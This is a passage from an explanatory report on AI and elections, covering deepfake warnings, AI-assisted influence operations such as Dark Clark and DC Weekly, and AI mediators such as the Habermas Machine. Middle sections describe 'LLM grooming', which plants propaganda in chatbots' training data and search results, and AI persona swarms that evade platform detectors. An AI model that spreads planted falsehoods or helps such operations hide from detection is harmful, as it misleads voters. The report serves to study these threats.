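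The German experiment found no effect on media trust either, even compared with an apology. People who thought the real video was fake trusted the media somewhat less, but they may have distrusted the media already. These experiments tested only one claim at a time. Years of such claims could have an effect that a single one does not, especially as only 23% to 33% of people in Schiff's control groups trusted the media.

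General warnings about deepfakes may do more damage than individual false claims. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested in two experiments whether warnings make voters distrust all political videos. The warnings made people more likely to think a video was fake even when it was real, and no better at telling real videos from fake ones.

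Warnings that make viewers more suspicious of all videos do the most harm where fakes are rare. Suppose viewers suspect 50% of fake videos and 30% of real ones, and a warning raises both figures by 20 percentage points. In a test with equal numbers of real and fake videos, their accuracy stays at 60%. But in a feed of 1,000 videos, of which only 20 are fake, they spot four more fakes and wrongly suspect 196 more real videos.

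More detailed training may help. In The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher describes a study in which written information and interactive games both made people better at spotting political deepfakes. Whether such training is worthwhile depends on how people then judge real videos, since someone who calls every video fake will catch every deepfake. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Walker that constant scepticism is tiring and can lead people to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise.

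Labels can do similar harm. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which labeling a headline as AI-generated lowered trust in it, even when it was true. Participants assumed that AI had written the whole article.

Lower trust does not always make people worse informed, however. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, by Campante, Durante and colleagues, reports an experiment with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a major German newspaper. Showing a randomly chosen group how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones lowered their trust in news, including the newspaper itself, by 0.1 standard deviations. Yet daily visits to the newspaper's digital content rose by 2.5% immediately afterwards, and after five months the rate at which subscribers left had fallen by about a third.

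Campante and colleagues explain that a reliable source becomes more valuable when others become less reliable. But these readers already had a reliable source. People who trust no newspaper might respond to a warning by following less news or by believing whatever suits their side.

The effect of a warning probably also depends on its content. ElectionBot's warnings about particular rumours made voters believe those rumours less without lowering their confidence in the vote count. An explanation of why a rumour is false gives people something to check it against, unlike a general warning that any video might be fake.

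### Whether the alarm did harm or prevented it

Alarm may also affect the policies people support. Jungherr and colleagues found that reading about campaigns' deceptive uses of AI made people more likely to want a halt to all AI development and use. Such a halt would also end useful applications, such as voter guides and translation. Simon and Altay argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that focusing on AI distracts from larger threats to elections, such as preventing eligible people from voting.

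People who warned about deepfakes can reply that their warnings worked. The technology companies signed their accord in February 2024, and officials and newsrooms had months to plan for fakes. If this preparation is why 2024 was fairly calm, the calm is not evidence that the warnings were exaggerated.

Before the 2026 midterms, the Associated Press and six other newsrooms tracked election misinformation together, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). One of them, the fact-checking site Lead Stories, debunked a fabricated television report that accused Sherrod Brown, a Democrat from Ohio, of sexual assault. NewsGuard has linked the clip to a Russian influence operation. This shows that newsrooms were ready, but not how many people would have believed the clip without that preparation.

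If preparation prevented harm, damaging fakes should be more common in countries and on platforms that prepared less, and should increase when companies relax their safeguards. If the threat was exaggerated, preparation should make little difference. Companies could help settle this by publishing how many deceptive requests their tools refused and how many fakes they removed before anyone saw them. Researchers could then compare similar elections held under stronger and weaker safeguards.

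No published study seems to have made that comparison, so the evidence is indirect. Kapoor and Narayanan found that people could have made the deceptive fakes of 2024 cheaply without AI, which counts against the idea that safeguards on AI tools prevented more of them. The safeguards also had gaps, as the Brennan Center's tests showed in 2026. Both findings suggest that demand for deceptive fakes was lower than people had feared.

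It is harder to tell how much preparation limits a fake's effect after its release. The quick response to the fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly may have kept her from losing votes in Ireland, but nobody can observe how the same election would have gone with a slower response.

The 2026 midterms were a partial test, because spending on AI ads rose enormously and the main image generators could still be used to make fake election scenes. But newsrooms were better prepared than in 2024, and nobody measured how many votes the fakes changed, so the apparent lack of a disaster fits both accounts.

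Institutions can prepare for deepfakes without telling every voter to distrust recordings. An election office, for example, can rehearse its response to a forged one. But companies might not have signed the accord without public pressure, so some of the useful preparation may have depended on the same alarm that made people doubt real videos.

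## Automated propaganda and invented personas

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway the public while hiding who is behind it. It usually needs more than a single forgery like the Russian-linked video about James Talarico. It also needs a steady supply of posts, articles and comments, and people who seem to have written them. Generative AI supplies all of these cheaply, but most of the AI-assisted operations that companies and researchers have exposed attracted few readers.

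### What AI changes and what it leaves alone

Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as Americans online around the 2016 presidential election. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* puts its staff at 400 and its peak output at almost 1,000 items a week. An LLM can draft that many posts within hours. It can also remove the foreign phrasing that used to expose operators, and write a biography for an invented author.

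Conversation used to be the hardest part of an invented persona to fake, because somebody fluent had to play the character. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes a case disclosed by Anthropic in which an operator gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate his writing. The operator then used the output in conversations with people who, according to Anthropic, did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted impostor.

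A propaganda operation that uses AI to write a million fluent posts still needs people to see and trust them. In its first report on such operations, published in 2024, OpenAI found that AI had helped them produce more content with fewer errors but that none had reached a large audience, as Michigan Public reported.

Propaganda operators try to reach audiences that others have built. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) describes an operation that translated articles into Spanish and placed them on Latin American news sites, sometimes as sponsored content. Another, which OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) traces to China, wrote to a YouTuber under the names of invented Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage videos critical of the United States. The pro-Russian Operation Overload emails its own fakes to fact-checkers and asks them to investigate,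 because a published correction also shows the fake to new readers.

Propagandists also imitate trusted news outlets to seem credible. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* that Russian fakes of this kind increased by 850% in a year. This figure does not measure how many people believed the fakes.

### How far documented operations have reached

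OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 1 means activity on one platform with little evidence that real people spread it, and category 2 means activity on several platforms with no such evidence. None of the five operations in the company's first report scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*.

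Results were similar in 2025. OpenAI (2025) put an Iranian operation called STORM-2035 in category 1 because its typical posts got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI placed another Iranian operation, which had an X account with 157 followers, at the low end of category 2.

The two operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) got much further. In the Iranian one, Bogus Bylines, operators invented seven Western journalists and used ChatGPT to fit their articles to each publication's guidelines and to write covering emails to editors. Almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

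The Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida, ran a column about the Iran war under the name of one of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins". It came through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper for years, so the publisher did not check who Hoskins was. The articles misled readers about who was making the arguments, which, Mina points out, were not necessarily false. A fact-checker looking only at the claims would miss this deception.

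Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that the articles drew few comments or reactions. OpenAI still rated the operation 4, a rating that seems to reflect where the articles appeared more than how many people they influenced.

OpenAI rated the Russian operation, Dark Clark, a 5. Its operators ran the Social Research Center, a supposed Latin American think tank with an invented leader named Mia Clark. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government's denial suggests that officials feared people would believe the recording, but it isn't evidence that many people did.

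Dark Clark also depended heavily on people. The think tank's Latin American employees contributed local knowledge and produced most of its original content, apparently without knowing that they were working for a Russian group.

A third operation shows that looking credible is not enough to attract readers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community based in Israel. The institute listed real experts who had never agreed to join, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, but its posts reached few people. Most of its articles did not need AI, since OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 it sampled were copied from elsewhere, as Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert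 influence operation* reports.

### A propaganda site before and after it adopted AI

DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet, was part of a Russian operation. Its operators switched to AI almost overnight, which makes it unusually easy to see what AI does for a propagandist. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023.

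Until 20 September, the operators copied articles from other sites almost word for word. After that, they had an LLM rewrite articles with a chosen slant. They sometimes forgot to delete the model's notes about its instructions, which helped the researchers date the change. Other leftover notes suggest the operators also used AI to score news stories and pick which ones to run.

Wack and colleagues found that the site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in earlier, busier months. The increase would have looked larger against the two slow months just before the switch. The researchers could not rule out other changes at the site, such as new staff.

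The team also measured how many topics each article mixed, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an article devoted to topic i. An article about a single topic scores 0, and the score rises as an article is spread across more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The researchers read this as a wider range of coverage, but they scored each article separately and then averaged the scores, so the rise shows only that individual articles became more mixed. The site also began to use mainstream American news and translated Russian state media, which is better evidence of a wider range. AI added the slant that the mainstream articles lacked.

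The researchers had 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. Articles from both periods made readers agree more with their main point. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible whichever articles they read. AI therefore let the operators publish more articles without an obvious loss of persuasiveness or credibility.

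The experiment could not show whether the extra articles attracted more readers, because the researchers chose what people read. DC Weekly's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated it. Most of the site's other articles were probably there to make it look like a real newspaper.

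### The warning about AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of malicious AI swarms, which are more capable than a site like DC Weekly. They define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone, adapt to people's responses, and work across several platforms with little human oversight. They fear that thousands of these agents could join online communities and make a fringe opinion look like the majority's.

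The argument begins with cost: if one operator can run thousands of convincing personas, a propagandist no longer needs to pay a large staff. There is good evidence that the personas can be convincing, including research in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than human-written ones. There is much less evidence that swarms of personas can operate without human direction in real politics. People still directed the Iranian and Russian operations that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026.

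Platforms would also have to fail to detect the personas. Detectors usually flag accounts that behave suspiciously alike, but AI agents can vary their wording and timing, so older detectors will probably struggle, though platforms may build better ones. Some platforms do little even about fakes that researchers report to them. According to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, Bluesky suspended 65% of Operation Overload's fake accounts, while researchers said X had taken minimal action.

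A false majority works only if people treat it as a reason to change their minds. People do tend to shift their opinions toward those of their peers. Repetition also makes a claim seem truer, an effect that *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* calls well established. But making an unfamiliar claim seem slightly truer is a much smaller effect than changing someone's opinion on abortion or their vote.

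The claim that swarms will sway whole populations is still a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms work and what they reward, and they expect some users to move to smaller communities or rely more on verified news outlets. They acknowledge that the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that only 1% of users saw 70% of its content. They think this shows the limits of human labour, which AI could overcome. It could equally mean that most people had no interest in the agency's content.

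### Whether demand sets the limit

A lack of interest would fit Simon and Altay's argument that demand for falsehoods, rather than supply, limits their influence. Suppose 1,000 people each read ten of the 100 articles a propaganda site publishes each week. Each article gets 100 readers on average. If AI lets the site publish 240 articles and its visitors have no more time to read, each article gets about 42 readers, and people read no more propaganda in total.

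Not all propaganda depends on fooling people. *Generative Propaganda*, a separate study from the similarly titled one on DC Weekly, draws on interviews in Taiwan and India and concludes that deception was not the main reason for using AI. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, partly to reduce legal and reputational risks.

The demand argument works well for websites that people have to choose to visit, but it is weaker when people can encounter propaganda without seeking it out. Readers of the Port St. Joe Star came across Hoskins's column in their usual newspaper. A false majority could likewise influence people who only glance at the replies under a post they would have read anyway.

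Harassment by a swarm of fake personas can do damage without reaching a wider audience or changing any voter's mind. A local councillor who gets thousands of abusive messages may leave politics before anyone finds out that the senders do not exist. Schroeder and colleagues treat such harassment as a separate danger.

### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

Chatbots could give propagandists an audience that their own websites can't attract. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network publishes the same articles across hundreds of web domains that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the network mainly targets the software that collects text for LLMs, a tactic known as LLM grooming. The network's design suggests this, but the operators might also be inflating their output to impress their funders.

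Propaganda can get into a chatbot's answers through its training data or web searches. Companies can exclude a known propaganda site from search results fairly easily, but it is harder to remove a falsehood that a model learned in training.

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims about 33% of the time. It tested 15 claims with neutral questions, leading questions, and requests from a user who wanted to produce disinformation. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of responses repeated disinformation. They also found that 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning that the source was unverified or disputed.

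The two tests' results differ less on links than on false claims, since about 12% of the responses in NewsGuard's test linked to the network. Differences between the questions probably explain much of the remaining gap. If a chatbot writes propaganda when a user asks for it, its safeguards are weak, but that doesn't show that Russian websites have contaminated its training data.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the bad answers mainly to data voids, topics on which a chatbot can find little reliable information. This explanation fits the false story about Talarico that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated in October 2026. A new rumour creates its own data void, so a propagandist may not need to spend years grooming chatbots. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) also reports that LLMs occasionally link directly to material from foreign operations. None of these tests measured how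 often ordinary users ask questions that produce such answers.

### What disclosures by AI companies can show

Much of the evidence on these operations comes from the companies whose products the operators used, because they can see instructions and drafts that outsiders rarely see. OpenAI's investigators said they could connect the Chinese operation's posts on X to its Spanish-language articles only because they could see how it had used AI.

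However, each company sees only part of an operation. OpenAI (2025) found that a Russian operation called Stop News had also tried to make videos with other companies' tools, but could not confirm which tools the operation ended up using. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an operation that Anthropic had exposed to an actor OpenAI had banned the year before. An operator who runs an open model on a private computer leaves no record with any AI company.

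Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that its cases are the most notable and novel the company found, not typical misuse. The rise in OpenAI's ratings from 1 and 2 to 4 and 5 is therefore weak evidence of a trend, especially as OpenAI assigns the ratings itself. Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, warned in 2024 against reading too much into OpenAI's first report, according to GZERO Media's *Generative influence*.

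Some undetected operations may have succeeded, but one that reached millions of people would probably attract journalists and platform investigators. The disclosures are therefore better evidence against enormous hidden campaigns than against small ones in private groups or local politics. They also do not show whether the campaigns change public opinion, which DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, regards as unsettled.

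Evidence from outside AI companies can supply some of what their records lack. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed DC Weekly without using such records. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), leaked documents suggest that GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

Comparing independent lists of operations could give a rough estimate of how many go unnoticed. Suppose an AI company finds 20 operations and outside researchers find ten, five of which are also on the company's list. The company has found half of the researchers' ten. If it finds the same share of all operations, there are about 40 in total, and 15 are on neither list. The estimate would be too low if the company and the researchers had shared leads, or if some operators were careful enough to avoid both.

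## AI as a mediator in political discussion

Invented personas do harm by deceiving the people in a conversation, but AI can also join openly to help people who disagree understand one another or agree on a text. Researchers have tested it for rephrasing messages, moderating meetings, and drafting group statements. Good results in one role are weak evidence about the others, because a program that softens a single message influences the outcome far less than one that writes the group's conclusion.

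### What limits ordinary deliberation

In an hour-long discussion, ten people can speak for six minutes each, but 1,000 people would get less than four seconds each. Organisers therefore keep groups small. Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected residents study an issue and make recommendations, typically have 50 to 200 members, according to *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026). Deliberative polls, which survey a representative sample before and after discussion, rarely exceed a few hundred. Both need trained facilitators, a venue and money to pay participants.

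Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, note that in small groups some people are heard more than others, and people may exaggerate their views to gain influence. Research on citizens' assemblies has found that discussion sometimes improves decisions and sometimes makes them worse.

James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised the deliberative poll, describes a trilemma among broad participation, political equality and thoughtful discussion. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain that a national vote achieves broad participation and equality but not thoughtful discussion, while a deliberative poll gives up broad participation. They hope AI can ease this trade-off by doing work that now requires a trained person in every room.

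### Rephrasing messages about gun policy

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an October 2022 experiment in which 1,574 Americans chatted online in pairs who disagreed about gun regulation. In randomly chosen pairs, one person had an assistant running on GPT-3, an early OpenAI LLM. At every other turn, the assistant offered three alternatives to the message the person had typed. One restated the partner's point to show understanding, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite.

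Suppose someone types, "Your background checks won't stop a single criminal." The assistant might suggest, "I understand that you want to keep guns away from dangerous people, but I doubt background checks would stop them." The writer could send this, edit it or keep the original.

People accepted two-thirds of the AI assistant's suggestions. Their partners benefited most, feeling more respected and understood. In chats with at least one suggestion, partners rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted chats did. They also became 2.5 points more willing to respect opponents' views on guns in general, and this increase was about 6 points in chats long enough for four suggestions. People who had the assistant did not clearly rate the conversation higher, but their respect for opponents rose by a similar amount.

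The AI assistant did not change participants' views on gun policy more than an ordinary chat did. Argyle and colleagues had hoped for this result, because they wanted to improve the conversation without promoting either side's position.

The 6-point figure is less certain than the others. Only 44% of participants were in chats that ran to full length, so the estimate assumes the suggestions did not affect who stayed. Nearly three months later, the researchers found no remaining effect. A messaging service could offer such suggestions every day, but people might ignore them or become suspicious of polite messages that software may have written.

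### Software that runs a meeting

Much of a moderator's work does not need an LLM. In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) describe a platform they built at Stanford University for video discussions among groups of about 8 to 15 people. Participants click a button to join a queue that everyone can see, and each turn lasts up to 45 seconds. Anyone who has been silent for about three minutes gets a private prompt, which may mention an argument the group has barely discussed. The group votes on when to change topic, and the software moves the group on if it overruns by 20%.

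The platform's AI transcribes speech, tracks which arguments have come up and flags possible abuse to human supervisors, who decide whether to step in. The platform does not summarise the discussion, check facts or take a position. Between 2018 and 2025, it hosted more than 30,000 people, and 54 of its deliberations had at least 100 participants each.

Gelauff and colleagues also report a randomised experiment in Finland. Participants met in person with a human moderator, joined an ordinary video call with a human moderator, or used the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. An audio-only study in Nepal mostly confirmed the result under worse technical conditions. Software can therefore take over a moderator's routine duties without much effect on how opinions change. Opinion change is only one measure of a good discussion, though, and the platform's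 developers say they have not managed to reproduce online the camaraderie that forms over coffee and shared meals.

An LLM that takes part in the discussion has had less success. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked 879 people in groups of three to divide real donations among charities after five-minute text discussions. In the larger of their two experiments, each group had one discussion without AI, one with an LLM that summarised what people had said, and one with an LLM that stepped in when it detected a problem, such as people agreeing without giving reasons.

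Neither version significantly increased agreement. Groups already agreed closely without help, with a median score of 91 out of 100 after the first discussion, so there was little room for improvement. Participants still preferred having the AI, often because they felt it included everyone. But the gap between the most and least talkative members hardly changed, and people wrote slightly fewer messages when the AI was present.

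The AI also seems to have affected where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 3.8 percentage points less with the summarising version than without AI, and 5.5 points less with the other version. Parisi and colleagues think this happened because the AI repeated unusual proposals, which made them seem more important. They had not planned this analysis and examined nine charities, so the exact figures need confirmation. If their explanation is right, a moderator can influence a decision just by choosing what to repeat.

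The study did not compare the model with human moderators, who might have had a similar influence. But a human moderator usually affects one meeting at a time. If a government used the same model in 1,000 meetings, the model could push all of them in the same direction.

AI might do better at showing people how they behave in meetings. In a laboratory study, *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026), teams that received this kind of AI feedback shared speaking time more evenly, but there were too few teams to rule out chance.

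AI can also help people prepare for a discussion without taking part in it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 Americans in groups of three discussed one of three policies, such as work requirements for Medicaid. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

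Discussion quality was 0.31 standard deviations higher after the chatbot than after the video, and 0.27 higher than after unassisted reflection. The gain was largest in groups whose members disagreed. People who used the chatbot also reported more empathy for those on the other side.

The same LLM acted as the chatbot and produced the quality scores, so high scores may partly reflect a style of reasoning that the chatbot encouraged. Li and colleagues compared the scores with another model's and had people review 108 messages, and both checks supported the scores. This kind of preparation is promising because the AI is absent when the group talks and so has fewer opportunities to steer the decision.

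### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher. It takes the views of people who disagree and writes a statement that as many of them as possible can endorse. Participants never talk to each other directly.

Suppose five residents consider whether their town should close its high street to cars. Each first writes a short opinion in private. Amira and Ben want cleaner air and safer crossings. Carol and Dan own shops and fear losing customers. Ewa would like a quieter street but drives her disabled father there.

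An LLM reads the five opinions and writes many candidate statements. The three in this example propose closing the street permanently, closing it on Saturdays with access for deliveries and disabled people, or keeping it open with wider pavements. A second model then predicts how each person would rank the statements, based on that person's written opinion.

| Resident | Predicted first choice | Second | Third |
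|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | Close permanently | Close on Saturdays | Keep open |
| Ben | Close permanently | Close on Saturdays | Keep open |
| Carol | Keep open | Close on Saturdays | Close permanently |
| Dan | Keep open | Close on Saturdays | Close permanently |
| Ewa | Close on Saturdays | Close permanently | Keep open |

The program uses a voting rule called the Schulze method to combine the rankings. If one option beats every other in a head-to-head vote, this rule selects it. Carol, Dan and Ewa prefer Saturday closure to permanent closure, so it wins that comparison by three votes to two. Amira, Ben and Ewa prefer it to keeping the street open, again by three to two. Saturday closure therefore wins, although only one person ranked it first. The rule also prevents several nearly identical statements from splitting the vote.

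So far the system has only simulated the election. The residents now rank the leading statements themselves and criticize the winner. Carol might write that Saturday is her busiest day. The system generates new statements from the opinions, the first winner and the criticisms, and repeats the selection. The revised statement might propose a three-month trial on Sundays and record that the group still disagrees about permanent closure. The residents rank the new statements, then choose between the original winner and the revised one. In the real experiments, each question took about 15 minutes.

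The simulated election matters more than the fluent writing. Tessler and colleagues tested the system with parts removed and report in their 2026 paper that the election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements. The model that predicted rankings was trained on earlier participants' votes, and it outperformed a larger general-purpose LLM without that training.

### What the Habermas Machine achieved

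The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups, with 439 people in total. One randomly chosen member of each group received training, wrote statements for the others, and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time.

The human mediators were not professionals, so this result does not show that AI is better than an experienced mediator. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the human mediators' 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The machine took seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. In a large consultation, that difference would matter more than the machine's 12-point lead in preference.

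Criticism from participants improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. In a separate experiment, revisions that used the criticisms did better than revisions that ignored them, so participants were not just rewarding their own extra effort.

The process also brought opinions closer together. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the minority's share of a group from the majority's, so a four-to-one split scored 60 percentage points and a three-to-two split scored 20. The score rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one person in a group of five joining the majority in one of every five discussions. Agreement did not rise in a comparison experiment in which 372 people only read and rated each other's opinions.

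Mediation seems to do more than expose people to other views, but the mediator may not have to be a machine. Opinions converged by a similar amount when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The participants discussed nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Agreement increased about as much as in the earlier experiments. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

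This test covered one part of an assembly. Participants heard no experts and had no time set aside for finding facts. The example assessment in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the Habermas Machine does not inform participants and that a separate system would have to do so. If all five residents of the invented town are wrong about how many shoppers arrive by car, the machine may summarize their views fairly and still repeat the error.

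### Whether agreement is the right aim

A statement can win wide support by avoiding everything people disagree about. In the invented town, "We want a thriving high street that works for everyone" would offend nobody but wouldn't help the council. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that larger groups might get short, bland statements if the system is designed only to win endorsement. In the small groups, outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', so blandness does not seem to explain its success there.

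Some critics object to consensus as an aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes the scholar Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought people should steer a discussion towards consensus. If Volpe is right, a system that maximises endorsement may undermine the independent reasoning that deliberation is supposed to encourage.

The machine's developers reply that common ground can include a clear account of what people still disagree about. A statement that the group supports a trial but is split on permanent closure would help a council more than a slogan or a forced compromise. But the machine's training rewards statements that people endorse, whether or not they describe the disagreement accurately. The test would be better if people were also asked whether the statement left out an objection they cared about.

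### Minority views and bias

The statements in the 2024 experiments represented minority views fairly well. In groups that disagreed at the start, the minority made up 29% of members on average. The researchers measured the weight of minority views by comparing each statement's position with those of the written opinions. The weight was 29% in the first statements and 36% in those revised after criticism. However, people's own opinions moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

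This analysis placed every text on a single line from agreement to disagreement, so it could miss someone who agrees with the majority for an unusual reason. For example, a statement could be perfectly balanced on closing the street but leave out Ewa's concern for her father.

The risk grows with the size of the group. Enríquez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhu and co-authors in which LLM summaries systematically underrepresented minority views and changed with the order of the contributions. The Habermas Machine may do better than an ordinary summary because it has special training and a voting rule, but its tests included at most five opinions per group.

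To handle 1,000 people, Tessler and colleagues propose 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for the whole group. Anyone could inspect the statements at each stage. However, an objection shared by 100 people, a tenth of the participants, would be lost before the second stage if they sat one to a table and every table's statement left it out.

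One solution is to publish several statements instead of one. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes a method called generative social choice, which aims to give every sufficiently large group with a shared view its own statement. This protects minorities better than a single statement does, but someone else still has to do the hard work of reaching a compromise.

The model can also introduce bias. In the virtual assembly, Tessler and colleagues found no clear link between how far the statements leaned to one side and how far opinions moved that way. This is reassuring about obvious slant, but the test would not detect subtler framing, such as the choice between calling a policy "car-free" and calling it "closed to traffic".

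Errors in the predicted rankings could also favour some participants. The 2026 paper warns that LLMs may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. A fluent writer would then have more influence on the simulated election than someone who struggles to put an opinion into words, although both have one vote. The developers suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings.

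Participants could also try to manipulate the system by misstating their views. Exaggeration is less useful because the voting rule counts the order of people's preferences and not their strength, but the temptation remains. Carol might claim to oppose even a one-day trial, hoping to get a weaker one.

### People who never meet

In the Habermas Machine's experiments, participants dealt only with the software. If Carol and Ewa took part, Carol would never hear Ewa describe how hard it is to get her father to the pharmacy. Carol might accept a good compromise without learning to trust Ewa, and without that trust the compromise may not survive its first problem. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation.

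Private mediation also has advantages. People may be more honest when nobody can judge them, and a quiet person's opinion gets the same treatment as a loud one's. Participants in the 2024 experiments often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. Feeling understood by others, which the gun-policy assistant improved, is a separate benefit.

How much direct conversation matters depends on the purpose. Neighbours trying to repair a relationship after a bitter dispute probably have to talk to each other, while a thousand strangers who need acceptable wording for a parking rule may not. Organisers can also combine the methods by letting a group meet, collecting opinions privately afterwards, and then bringing the draft back for discussion.

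### Where AI should stay out

Lazar and Manuali argue for keeping LLMs away from formal democratic decisions. They believe some parts of the democratic process are valuable beyond the results they produce, so automating them would lose that value even if the results were good. People with unequal power and deep moral disagreements also need fair and transparent procedures to reconcile their interests, and an LLM's prediction of how citizens would vote cannot replace such procedures.

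They are more favourable to LLMs in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account. Enríquez and colleagues adopt the same division. Under this division, residents could use the Habermas Machine to prepare a proposal, but the council would still have to debate and vote on it.

This division fits the machine's developers' view that its statements are proposals for people to accept, change or reject. The boundary is less clear in practice, because a council would find it politically difficult to reject a single polished statement that 1,000 residents have endorsed. Whoever chose the question and the voting rule would also have influenced the decision already. Publishing the opinions, the rejected drafts and the rule would at least let opponents check how the statement was produced.

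Reber (2025) is more critical. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* describes many AI-supported participation tools as an "engineers' democracy" that produces better surveys instead of deliberation. This description partly fits the virtual assembly, where people wrote, ranked and criticised but never spoke to one another. It fits the Stanford platform less well, because people there do most of the deliberating themselves.

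### From experiments to real decisions

Enríquez and colleagues support AI-assisted deliberation but concede that the evidence shows its components can work "in carefully designed settings", not that they already work reliably in general use. Those settings differ from politics in that most participants were paid volunteers, the researchers had chosen the questions carefully, and no law depended on the outcome. Tessler and colleagues say it is still unknown whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real, and whether trust in the machine would survive political attacks.

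AI mediation may also discourage people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were sceptical of the technology. If sceptics stay away, the mediator can find common ground only among those who take part. Organisers could reduce this problem by offering a human moderator as an alternative, though that would reduce the savings.

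Even willing participants have limited time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI can combine thousands of opinions, but people must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them. People's attention would then no longer limit the discussion, but participants would lose most of what they might learn from each other.

Such representatives may also disagree less than the people they stand for. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), groups of AI agents imitated human groups that had discussed a reasoning problem. The agents reached full consensus far more often than the humans had. A council that consulted only the agents could conclude that a dispute was settled when residents were still divided.

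## AI that reads public comments and answers citizens for governments

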